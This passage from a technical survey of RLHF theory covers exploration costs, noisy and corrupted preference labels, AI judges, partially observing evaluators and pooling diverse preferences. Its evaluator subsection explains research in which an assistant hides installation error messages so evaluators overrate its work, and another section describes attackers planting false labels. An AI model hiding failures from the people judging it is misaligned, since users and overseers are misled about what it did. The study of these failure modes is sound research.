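The number of rewards does not depend on coverage. With R = 1, d = 10 and β = ε = 0.1, it is about 10,000. The number of draws has the right dependence on C, but the other factors are huge. For C = 1,000, the algorithm needs about 10¹³ draws, which would take over 300 years at 1,000 responses per second. Even after training, the policy needs about C draws per answer.

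Foster and colleagues also tried to prove that this extra sampling is unavoidable. XPO and VPO change the training objective and then explore only with policies from the linear class. Foster and colleagues stated a theorem that no such method can be efficient in both data and computation, even if its running time can grow polynomially with e^(1/β). Their proof assumed the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, so whether a method that changes only the training objective can match SpannerSampling is open again. Nobody has shown how to optimise XPO's objective in polynomial time, since its bonus makes the problem non-convex.

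| Result | What it rules out | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | Polynomial time when optimal values are linear | NP ≠ RP | Stands |
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | Time d^O(log d/log log d) for the same problem | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
| Kane and colleagues, 2023 | Less than exponential time in features and episode length | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
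| Foster and colleagues, 2025 | Few draws when the reference policy has poor coverage | None | Stands |
| Foster and colleagues, 2025 | Efficient exploration by changing only the training objective | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |

Even a running time proportional to C is infeasible for long texts. In the earlier example, where the ideal response had 100 word fragments, C was 2¹⁰⁰. Foster and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes run much faster by exploring one fragment at a time, working backwards from the last. The running time then depends on the largest ratio for a single fragment, which is 2 in this example.

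That result requires the best policy to have the same linear form at every fragment. A reward that is linear in the features of the text does not guarantee this, because the value of a fragment depends on all the ways the model might finish it. Its polynomial factors are also much worse than SpannerSampling's, and Foster and colleagues present the theorem as a proof of concept.

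## Random mistakes and systematic bias in the labels

Most of the theorems above assume that people choose according to a known link function. Real labels also contain slips, prejudices and judgements based on missing information, and collecting more labels corrects only some of these errors. Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B 55% of the time. If the feedback channel adds only random noise, A still wins more than half of the comparisons, and enough labels will reveal this preference. Now suppose B sounds more confident, and this lowers A's share to 45%. A wins a majority of 100 labels about 13% of the time but almost never wins a majority of 10,000, so collecting more labels makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

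### Random flips

In the simplest model of carelessness, a person reverses the intended label with probability f, whatever the pair. If the intended label favours the better output with probability p = σ(Δ), the recorded label favours it with probability

p_obs = f + (1 − 2f)p.

The curve that links the reward gap Δ to the recorded labels is therefore flatter by a factor of 1 − 2f. By the earlier formula, the information in one label is

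(1 − 2f)² σ′(Δ)² / (p_obs(1 − p_obs)).

At a tie, p and p_obs are both ½, so the flips reduce the information by a factor of exactly (1 − 2f)². For f = 0.2 this factor is 0.36, and the learner needs about 2.8 times as many labels. For f = 0.4 it is 0.04, and the learner needs 25 times as many. Larger gaps cost more:

| Flip rate | Extra labels needed at a gap of 0 | At a gap of 2 | At a gap of 5 |
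|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times | 1.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | 22 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 5.2 times | 68 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 58 times | 900 times |

The learner estimates a large gap in quality from how often the worse output wins. At a gap of 5, the worse output wins 0.7% of careful comparisons, so a flip rate of 1% produces more of these wins than the difference in quality does.

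If the learner knows f, it can recover p as (p_obs − f)/(1 − 2f), so the flips only increase the number of labels it needs. The learner knows f when the flips are deliberate, as in randomised response, an old survey technique for protecting privacy. Each person's label flips with a chosen probability before anyone else sees it. With f = 0.2, a recorded label changes an observer's odds about the person's real preference by a factor of at most 4.

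Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study such labels in a fixed dataset of n pairs, assuming linear rewards for two-stage RLHF and log-linear policies for DPO. Their bound for DPO with randomly flipped labels shrinks like n^(−1/2), the same rate as without noise. Reducing this bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many labels, compared with 10,000 times as many for the best earlier bound, which shrank like n^(−1/4).

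An unknown flip rate causes an error that more labels do not remove. With a flip rate of f = 0.2 and a true gap of 2, the better output wins 73% of the recorded comparisons. A learner that assumes no flips will estimate the gap as 0.99. The learner's estimate can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39, however large the true gap is, because the worse output wins at least 20% of the recorded comparisons.

The learner still ranks the two outputs correctly, but the best policy can depend on the size of the gaps between rewards. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have rewards of 4, 0 and −1, and people compare A with B and B with C. A risky action leads to A a quarter of the time and to C otherwise, for an average reward of 0.25. A safe action always leads to B. If people flip 20% of their labels and the learner ignores this, its reward estimates converge to 1.32, 0 and −0.57. The risky action then appears to average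 −0.10, so the learner chooses the safe one.

Comparing A with C directly would expose the problem, because those labels give an estimated gap of 1.36, while the other two estimated gaps add up to 1.89. In principle, a learner could estimate f from many such mismatches, but it would have to assume that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, because a different link function could produce similar mismatches.

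When flip rates vary from pair to pair, the learner can even rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and people compare A and B only with C. A is long, so tired annotators flip 30% of the labels on it, compared with 5% for B. A then beats C 65% of the time and B beats C 71% of the time, so the learner ranks B above A, even though each label was more likely to be right than wrong.

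### Disagreement between annotators

To check the quality of labels, researchers often give the same pairs to several people. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations and agreed 71% of the time.

These rates do not reveal how often people make mistakes. Each of the following situations would produce 73% agreement:

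- Every pair has a reward gap of 1.65, and everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model, picking the better answer 84% of the time.
- Every pair has one clearly better answer, and people flip 16% of their labels by accident.
- In 46% of pairs everyone picks the same answer. In the rest, the answers are equally good and people choose at random.
- In every pair, 84% of people firmly prefer one answer and 16% firmly prefer the other.

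Random choices between equally good answers do no harm, and a minority with firm preferences may have different values, which the next section covers. Asking the same person twice helps distinguish the cases, because people with firm preferences will nearly always repeat their labels. In the other three cases, people will repeat their labels only 73% of the time, provided they have forgotten their earlier choices.

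*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in human preference datasets into four broad groups: annotation errors, unclear tasks, response style, and refusals to answer.

A single label can result from either a mistake or a bias. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The other correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa but added a long caveat about how political positions can change. The dataset records the same label whether the person who picks the first answer believes it, which is an error, or knows it is wrong but dislikes the caveat more.

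Discarding every pair on which annotators disagree is therefore a poor way to clean a dataset. It removes some random mistakes, but it also removes many pairs whose responses are close in quality, and under the Bradley-Terry model the rate of disagreement shows how large the reward gap between two responses is.

### Corrupted labels in a fixed dataset

Errors do more damage when they are concentrated on a few kinds of pair, which might happen if some annotators misread an instruction or an attacker planted false labels. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) studies the worst such case, in which an attacker inspects a dataset of n labelled pairs of trajectories and can change both the labels and the trajectories in up to a fraction c of the pairs. The task is a linear MDP with d features and H steps.

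Their learner tries to identify the corrupted pairs by how badly they fit:

1. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood.
2. It sets aside the share c of the pairs whose labels are least probable under that reward.
3. It refits the reward to the remaining pairs, and repeats the last two steps until the likelihood hardly improves.

The learner then computes a policy with an offline method that also tolerates corruption. Where coverage is weak, it adds pessimism. The suboptimality gap is the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/√n and a term that depends on c, which no amount of data removes. How fast the second term grows with c depends on coverage:

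| What the data cover | Order of the remaining gap | For c = 1% | For c = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | about c | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The target policy, by a condition on its average features | √c | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The target policy, by a condition on differences between features | c^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |

The last two conditions are not directly comparable, and the slower rate in the last row is partly due to the algorithm used, which learns only the value of the best policy for each candidate reward. The algorithm behind the √c rate also learns how this value changes with the reward, which makes its search more accurate.

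Coverage matters because an attacker can concentrate the false labels. With 10,000 pairs and c = 1%, the attacker controls 100 labels. If only 100 pairs test some combination of features, the attacker can reverse the label on every one of them. Doubling the dataset also doubles the number of false labels, so the attacker can still do this.

The table leaves out large factors. The √c bound also contains H²d^(3/2), which is about 3,200 for ten steps and ten features. The rewards of two trajectories can differ by at most about 63 in this setting, so even with all other constants equal to 1, the bound is informative only if the attacker changed fewer than about one pair in 2,500.

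Discarding labels that fit badly also introduces error when none of the labels are corrupted. If people compare two outputs whose rewards differ by 5, they prefer the worse one 0.7% of the time. A learner set to allow for 1% corruption will discard all of those labels. The remaining labels all favor the better output, so the estimated gap in reward grows to whatever limit was set for it. This is consistent with the theorem because its error term contains a factor that is exponential in the size of the trajectories' features.

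Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these results were either suboptimal or had gaps in their proofs. The rates above come from a later version, dated July 2026. Zhou and colleagues study a simpler attack, which corrupts only the labels, when labels are also flipped deliberately for privacy. They found that corruption is harder to handle when it happens after the flips than before them.

To see why, suppose an attacker changes 3% of the labels and f = 0.4. If the attacker acts before the flips, the average label shifts by up to 3 points. The flips shrink this shift to a fifth of its size, and the learner's correction for the flips then restores it. If the attacker acts after the flips, the correction magnifies the shift from 3 points to 15. Strong privacy protection therefore makes a dataset more vulnerable to later tampering.

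### Several imperfect sources

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, March 2026) proves a limit on how much collecting labels from more people can help when the labels are unreliable. In each of K episodes, the learner runs its current policy and a fixed reference policy, and M sources, which may be people, AI judges or simple rules, each label the resulting pair of trajectories.

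For each source and episode, take the difference between the source's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory and an ideal judge's probability. The total of these differences over all episodes, ignoring their signs, is at most w for each source. Up to logarithmic factors, every learner then has regret of at least order

max(√(K/M), w)

on some problem, with a cap at K.

With K = 10,000, M = 4 and w = 500, the random noise contributes √2,500 = 50 and the bias contributes 500. With 400 sources instead of four, the noise term would fall to 5, but the bound would stay at 500. For four sources, the two terms are equal at w = 50, an average deviation of half a percentage point per label. Real annotators probably deviate from any ideal judge by more than that, so after the first few sources it would be better to reduce their bias than to add more sources.

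The proof of the second term uses a simple problem. One of two actions beats the reference 55% of the time and the other 50%, but every source answers by tossing a coin, so the labels contain no information about which action is better. A source deviates from the ideal judge by 0.05 when the learner picks the better action and not at all otherwise, so its total deviation over 10,000 episodes is at most 500. If each action is equally likely to be the better one, any learner picks the worse action in half the episodes on average and loses 5,000 × 0.05 = 250. The argument holds for any number of sources.

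Regret here means lost probability of beating the reference policy, not lost reward. When the reference policy is weak, a policy can have small regret and still lose considerable reward, because strong responses with different rewards beat a weak response almost equally often.

Shi and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches the lower bound. When the dynamics are known and the reward is linear in d features, its regret is of order d√(K/M) + dw, up to logarithmic factors. If the dynamics are unknown, the bound has another term for learning them. Adding sources does not reduce this term, because all the sources label the same trajectories.

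The algorithm gives less weight to labels on unfamiliar pairs because a biased label does the most harm there, where the reward functions that still fit the data disagree most. In the earlier example with four outputs, the only comparison of B with C determined the weight of a feature. A learner that weights all labels equally and allows only for random noise can have regret of order w√K, according to an argument Shi and colleagues adapt from research on corrupted bandits. With w = 10 and K = 10,000, w√K is 1,000, whereas the lower bound for the best possible learner is 50.

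To set these weights, the algorithm needs an upper limit on w, which nobody can determine from the labels. Guessing √(K/M) doesn't raise the order of the regret, because noise already causes regret of that order. But if the true w is larger than the guess, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

All sources can share a bias if they lack the same information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of what an agent did. In their example, an assistant that installs graphics drivers can hide error messages from the user by redirecting them.

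Suppose a failed installation with a visible error has reward −2. A failure with a hidden error is worse, at −3, because the user doesn't know anything is broken. Changing nothing on the computer has reward 0. When there is no error message, the evaluator believes there is an 80% chance that the assistant changed nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The expected reward is then −0.6, so the evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the visible one with probability σ(1.4), or about 80%. These labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, given what the evaluator believes.

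Lang and colleagues prove that this problem remains even with unlimited comparisons. If the evaluator's observation is a fixed function of the trajectory, RLHF learns to give each trajectory the reward the evaluator expects after seeing that observation, so the best policy under the learned reward is the one that looks best to the evaluator.

If that policy is not truly the best, they prove that it must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes evaluators overestimate its results more than they would the best policy's. Hiding errors has this effect, since the evaluator in the example overestimates a hidden failure by 2.4. In overjustification, the policy gives up true value to correct an unfavourable impression. Suppose a quiet installation is worth 5 but looks worth 3, while one with long, reassuring logs is worth 4 and looks worth 4. RLHF then favours the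 long logs and loses 1 in true value.

The problem arises because the evaluator's belief does not change when the policy does. An evaluator who knew that the assistant always hides its failures would not take a missing error message as a sign of success. Lang and colleagues show that the learned objective would be correct if evaluators knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its environment, but they call this case unrealistic.

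A learner could instead model what evaluators see and believe, but even perfect knowledge of their beliefs may not be enough. In the example, the learner can infer from labels on trajectories without an error message only the average reward over a mixture of 80% untouched and 20% hidden failure. Rewards of 0 for untouched and −3 for hidden failure fit these labels, and so do −0.75 and 0. Unless other observations separate the two cases, the learner can't tell whether hiding an error is terrible or harmless. Lang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears in some environments but allows arbitrarily large regret in others. Giving evaluators the full log addresses the problem more directly, if they have time to read it.

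### When honest and reversed labels look the same

If people judge badly only on certain prompts, one could try to identify those prompts and collect more labels there. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, analyses this idea with two possible worlds. The worlds have the same rewards except on a share q of prompts, where the better action in one world is the worse action in the other. On those prompts the labels have a bias of size b. Let γ be the average reward that a learner loses by using the best policy for the wrong world. The stated theorem is that after n queries, every learner has a gap of at least

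(γ/4) · e^(−nqI), where I = 4b · artanh(2b),

in one of the two worlds.

Because the bound falls exponentially in n, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap. For q = 5% and b = 0.1, the bound falls to a hundredth of γ after about 790 labels and to a thousandth after about 1,360.

The more serious problem is that the definition of the labels allows two worlds with opposite better actions and opposite biases to produce identical labels. In one world, action 1 is better on the biased prompts and labels favour the better action with probability ½ + b = 0.6, so action 1 wins 60% of the time. In the other world, action 2 is better but labels favour the better action with probability ½ − b = 0.4, so action 1 again wins 60% of the time.

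A learner then cannot tell the worlds apart, however many labels it collects. It can do no better than choose between the two policies at random, which leaves a gap of γ/2. If the two actions differ in reward by 1, γ is 0.05 and the gap stays at 0.025. After 10,000 labels, the stated bound is below 10⁻¹⁹. It is still a valid lower bound, but it is far below the actual gap because it doesn't account for the learner's inability to distinguish the worlds.

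A flag marking the biased prompts helps only if the learner also knows the direction of the bias. If it knows that labels on flagged prompts tend to favour the worse action, it can choose the action the majority rejects. A second theorem in the paper holds that the flag alone solves the problem. The learner would follow the majority of labels on flagged prompts, and about 230 labels would bring the gap down to γ/100. With the labels as defined, however, the majority favours action 1 in both worlds, so the learner picks the same policy in both and is wrong in one of them.

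The proofs avoid this difficulty by assuming that action 1 wins 60% of comparisons in one world and 40% in the other. But the labels can then favour the better action in both worlds, which makes them noisy rather than biased. The logarithmic growth is what one would expect when distinguishing two weighted coins. The latest version, which Gaikwad posted on 15 September 2025, still has this mismatch.

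Finding the direction of a bias requires information from outside the biased channel. This information could come from an expert's review, a test that runs the code, or the eventual outcome of a piece of advice. A few such checks can be more useful than any number of ordinary labels.

### Labels from AI judges

The difference between noise and bias is especially important with AI judges, which make labels cheap. Suppose a language model compares a new policy's answers with an old one's and overstates the new policy's win rate by 10 percentage points, perhaps because it rates long answers too highly. Collecting a million labels reduces the random error to 0.05 points but does not reduce the 10-point bias.

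Adding judges does not help much if they make similar mistakes. If m judges are equally noisy and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as precise as that of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent judges. For ρ = 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and an unlimited number are equivalent to two. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share. In the bound of Shi and colleagues, adding judges increases M but does not reduce w.

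A few human labels can correct the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced one method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It uses the judge on many pairs and people on a random sample of the same pairs, as in this example:

1. The judge labels 100,000 pairs and prefers the new policy's answer in 62% of them.
2. People label 1,000 of these pairs, chosen at random, and disagree with the judge on 200. In 150 of those, the judge favours the new policy and people favour the old one. In the other 50 it is the reverse.
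3. The judge therefore overstates the new policy's win rate by (150 − 50)/1,000, or 10 points, and the corrected estimate is 52%.

The standard error of the corrected estimate is 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 points from the 1,000 human labels alone. The judge's 100,000 labels therefore improve precision only as much as about 300 more human labels would. The benefit grows quickly as the judge gets better. If people disagreed with it on only 50 of the 1,000 pairs, 45 of them in the new policy's favour, the combined labels would be as precise as about 4,900 human labels.

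With a poor judge, the simple correction can be worse than ignoring the judge. This happens at 66% agreement, the rate at which the automated grader in *GDPval* matched the human experts. A refinement avoids this by giving the judge's labels less weight when they predict people's labels badly. In the example with 200 disagreements, the best weight is 0.63, and the result is equivalent to about 1,600 human labels.

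The same idea works for fitting a reward model. The learner computes the gradient of the log-likelihood on the AI judge's labels, then adds the gradient for human labels minus the gradient for AI labels, averaged over the pairs that have both. On average, the result equals the gradient that human labels on all the pairs would give.

The human sample limits how well the correction works. If 1% of the pairs concern medical advice, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them, too few to reveal a bias specific to medicine. The human labels must also cover the kind of outputs the judge is scoring. Training may move the policy's answers towards whatever the judge overrates, so an estimate of the judge's bias from the start of training can soon be out of date. Because the method corrects the judge towards the human labels, any bias in those labels remains, including one caused by an error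 message that nobody saw.

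## Preferences that no single reward function describes

Even when people label honestly and carefully, there may be no reward function that fits their labels. Suppose Ann ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cal ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward function that matched all three majorities would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

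If each pair has the same number of labels, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward. It therefore predicts a 50% win rate in every comparison, although the majority side wins each one 67% of the time. If people compare A with C less often than the other two pairs, the fit ranks A first and C last, so the ranking depends on how often people compare each pair. One person's preferences can also form a cycle, and Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Tversky from 1969 that found this.

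### The von Neumann winner

Without a reward function, there is no "best policy" in the usual sense. A common substitute is the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, it gives each answer a third of the time. Against a policy that always answers A, it ties when it answers A, wins a third of the comparisons when it answers B and wins two thirds when it answers C. Counting a tie as half a win, its average win rate is one half. A policy that always answers A would lose 67% of the time to one that always answers C.

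Such a policy exists whenever the number of possible outputs is finite. Suppose two players each choose a policy, with the win rate as the payoff, and let v be the highest win rate a player can guarantee when it reveals its policy first. If the opponent reveals first, the opponent can guarantee itself v, which leaves the player 1 − v. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of revealing makes no difference when policies can be randomised, so v = 1 − v and v is one half.

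*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the von Neumann winner to Kreweras and notes that social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call it a maximal lottery. If one answer beats every other by majority, it always gives that answer.

A policy that is hard to beat can still serve people badly. Add a fourth answer D to the example, with these rewards:

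| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Cal | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The win rate doesn't measure how much people gain or lose. A, B and C each beat D by two votes to one, so the von Neumann winner still mixes A, B and C and never gives D. Each person then gets 0.65 on average, while always answering D would give everyone 0.9.

The same thing can happen with a single person when outcomes are random. In the earlier example, one action always earned 1, and the other averaged 1.81 but lost 90% of single comparisons. The von Neumann winner takes the first action, but Wang and colleagues note that it matches the reward-maximising policy when a reward function explains the preferences and transitions are deterministic.

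### Finding it by playing a game

Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 how to turn the search for a von Neumann winner in an MDP into a two-player game. Each player acts in its own copy of the MDP and sees only what happens there. After both finish an episode, the first player receives a payoff equal to the probability that a person prefers its trajectory to the second player's. At an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, each player's policy is a von Neumann winner.

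The game is easiest to solve when people judge only the final state, such as how clean a robot leaves a kitchen. Each player can then run an existing algorithm for adversarial MDPs, in which an opponent may change the rewards every episode. A person compares the two final states, and the player whose state they prefer gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. If both players' average regret is small, neither could have done much better with any fixed policy, so a random mix of the policies that either player used is close to a von Neumann winner.

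For a tabular MDP with S states, A actions and H steps, this takes polynomial computing time and on the order of S²AH³/ε² rounds to find a policy that wins at least ½ − ε of the time against any other. With 25 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, that is 250 million rounds, each with one human query. For linear MDPs with d features, the bound is of order d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, or 10²⁸ rounds for ten features, ten steps and the same ε. When people judge whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt an optimistic algorithm similar to P-OMLE. They bound the number of samples it needs but not its running time.

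Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, study the version closest to language-model training, a contextual bandit with a KL penalty. A policy π playing against π′ receives

P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Each player incurs a penalty for its own distance from the reference policy, and the game has a single equilibrium. The learner fits a preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that the first response is preferred to the second.

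For a fixed dataset of n labelled pairs, their algorithm is pessimistic. It keeps every preference model that fits the labels about as well as the best one, then picks the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff under the worst of these models and the worst opponent. Its guaranteed payoff falls short of the equilibrium's by at most

4 √(2C · log(N/δ) / n)

with probability 1 − δ, where N is the number of candidate preference models and C measures coverage. For a million candidates, C = 10 and 95% confidence, a gap of 0.1 takes about 540,000 pairs.

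The coverage condition is stricter than it is with a reward function, where the data only had to cover the best policy's responses. The data must now cover equilibrium responses paired with anything an opponent might say, because without a common scale, comparing A with B tells us nothing about how A compares with D. Ye and colleagues doubt that real data meet this condition, since they measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, one of which could have supplied the other's training data.

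They therefore also propose an online algorithm, which collects a new batch of comparisons before each update. The algorithm trains one policy toward the equilibrium and uses a second to provide informative opponents for the first. The analysis replaces coverage with a measure similar to the eluder dimension. Later work on such games has found fast rates under a KL penalty.

In their experiments, a preference model did better than a Bradley-Terry reward model trained from the same base model on the same data, mainly on reasoning questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 74.2% to 80.7% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 87.8% to 94.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one, while chat and safety scores barely changed. The gain may have little to do with circular preferences, since a model that reads two solutions side by side can also check one against the other.

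### Pooling labels from people who disagree

Most RLHF systems fit one reward to everyone's labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people have different rewards, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a response's average win rate against the others. The result assumes unlimited labels on uniformly chosen pairs and no restriction on the reward function.

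At the maximum likelihood estimate, the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each response's reward is zero, which requires the model's predicted average win rate for that response to equal the observed one. The predicted rate rises with the fitted reward, so ranking the responses by fitted reward gives the same order as ranking them by observed average win rate.

In the following population, everyone always chooses the response with the higher reward.

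| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group 1 (55% of people) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reward for group 2 (30%) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reward for group 3 (15%) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0.165 | 0.185 | **0.235** |
| Average win rate | 55% | **65%** | 30% |
| Fitted Bradley-Terry reward | 0.71 | **0.99** | 0 |

C has the highest average reward because group 3 likes it so much, but the fit ranks it last. The fit ranks B first, which few people rank last. A beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, so the von Neumann winner always gives A, the response with the lowest average reward. Engineers who replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting would also put A first.

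Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic case, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training on the pooled reward teaches the chatbot to leave it out. If 80% of users lose 0.1 from the extra text and 20% gain 5, users gain 0.92 on average when the chatbot mentions the grant, but the fitted reward is higher by ln 4, or 1.39, when it doesn't.

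They also proved that no other way of processing the comparisons solves the problem in general, because two populations can rank responses differently by average reward and still produce the same data, even with unlimited labels. The pooled fit does rank responses correctly if people's deviations from the average reward follow the same distribution for every response and are independent across responses. The grant violates this condition, because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about ordinary advice.

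A count of wins also depends on which responses are in the pool. Suppose the pool for the table above contains six paraphrases of B instead of one, and people choose between paraphrases at random. B's average win rate falls to 54%, below A's 55%, so A now comes first although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone must first decide how to measure similarity. They also report a 2024 theorem showing that a fitted linear reward can rank one response below another even when every person prefers the first.

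### How much average reward can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how much average reward a method can lose when users' preferences differ. It considers one prompt and users whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(s · (difference in reward)), where a larger s means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward the method achieves with unlimited data.

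If each user labels only one pair, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible responses. For s = 10 this is about 5, as the following population shows. For 9.06% of users, one special response is worth 1 and all the others nothing. For everyone else, the special response is worth nothing and each of the others 0.02. The special response then wins exactly half of its comparisons, like all the others, so the labels contain no sign that it is different. Its average reward is 0.091, and that of every other response is 0.018.

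Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy towards the von Neumann winner, reaches this lower bound exactly. RLHF can do worse. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so the same limits apply to it.

| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
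| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large s, the worst case for RLHF without a KL limit lies between about s and s²/4. Noise helps here, as it did in the lemma on noiseless labels, because the logistic curve is almost straight when s is small, so win rates follow average rewards closely.

Limiting the KL divergence from the reference policy leaves the Nash learning bound unchanged but can make RLHF exponentially worse in s. Take s = 10 and three responses P, Q and R. One user in 5,000 values Q at 1 and both P and R at 0. Everyone else values R at 1, P at 0.1 and Q at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve R. P and Q almost never beat R, but Q does so slightly more often because of the few users who value it. The fitted reward therefore ranks Q above P, although 73% of people would choose P over Q if asked directly.

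Suppose the reference policy almost never gives R, and the KL limit leaves room only to shift probability between P and Q. RLHF shifts it to Q, whose average reward is 0.0002, even though P's is 0.1. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it uses the win rate of P against Q directly. The example requires comparisons from a very different distribution than the reference policy's, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match. If the pairs are drawn in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed s.

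These ratios can exaggerate the practical loss. In the population with the special response, a distortion of 5 corresponds to a loss of only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which comparisons do not determine. Adding 1 to every reward in that population leaves the labels unchanged but lowers the ratio from 5 to 1.07.

### Labelling to get one's way

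Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under a Borda count people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the population with three groups, B comes first, but group 1 likes A best. Suppose some members of group 1, making up 25% of all people, falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's average win rate drops from 65% to 52.5%, and A comes first with 55%. If all of group 1 did this, however, the response they like least, C, would win with 57.5%.

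Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (August 2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that everyone's reward is linear in the same fixed features and that the deployed model chooses between two options at a time, on questions from the same distribution as in training. They prove that pooled RLHF then gives each person the same average welfare as they would get from a lottery that answers each question by copying a random labeller's choice. When labellers choose without noise, nobody can gain by lying, since a false label only makes the lottery more likely to give an answer that the liar dislikes.

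The two results differ in how the model chooses a response after the fit. Wojtowicz and colleagues let the model choose each option with its fitted Bradley-Terry probability, so a response that wins 55% of the labels is still often not chosen. In the example of strategic labelling, the policy always gives the top-ranked response, so a small change in the label counts can change every answer. Training with a weak KL penalty is closer to the second case.

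If a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite, the lottery mostly follows the majority, and its distortion has no upper limit. Such extreme conflicts did not arise in four real datasets, including ones on kidney allocation and chatbot responses, so the lottery lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise average welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a chosen floor. The solution is a weighted average of people's rewards, with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall too low. RLHF, the lottery and plain welfare maximisation each left some of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset worse off than random choices would have. A floor prevents this but lowers average welfare, and most of the reduction comes from protecting a small number of people.

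*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes to limit manipulation during fitting by estimating each labeller's weights separately, taking the median for each feature and choosing a policy pessimistically. Suppose five people's weights on a feature are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5. If the last person labels as if their weight were −5, the average falls from 0.12 to −0.78, but the median stays at 0.2. The protection is only approximate, because each person's weights are uncertain and a labeller can still influence the pessimistic choice within that uncertainty.

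### The claimed trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in their position paper, *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, that these difficulties are part of a more general impossibility. They hold that no RLHF system can at once be representative of diverse values, robust to attacks and changed conditions, and tractable, meaning that the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially. They say in the abstract that they prove that achieving both representativeness and robustness takes a number of operations exponential in the "context dimensionality".

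The paper defines the three properties and gives an "informal trilemma statement", but it has no formal theorem or proof. It states its lower bounds without deriving them, and its limitations section calls them "complexity sketches". One bound has the population size in the denominator, so the required work would shrink as the population grows, the reverse of what the paper argues. The paper also gives figures for how unrepresentative current systems are, but says elsewhere that it offers no empirical validation of where they stand.

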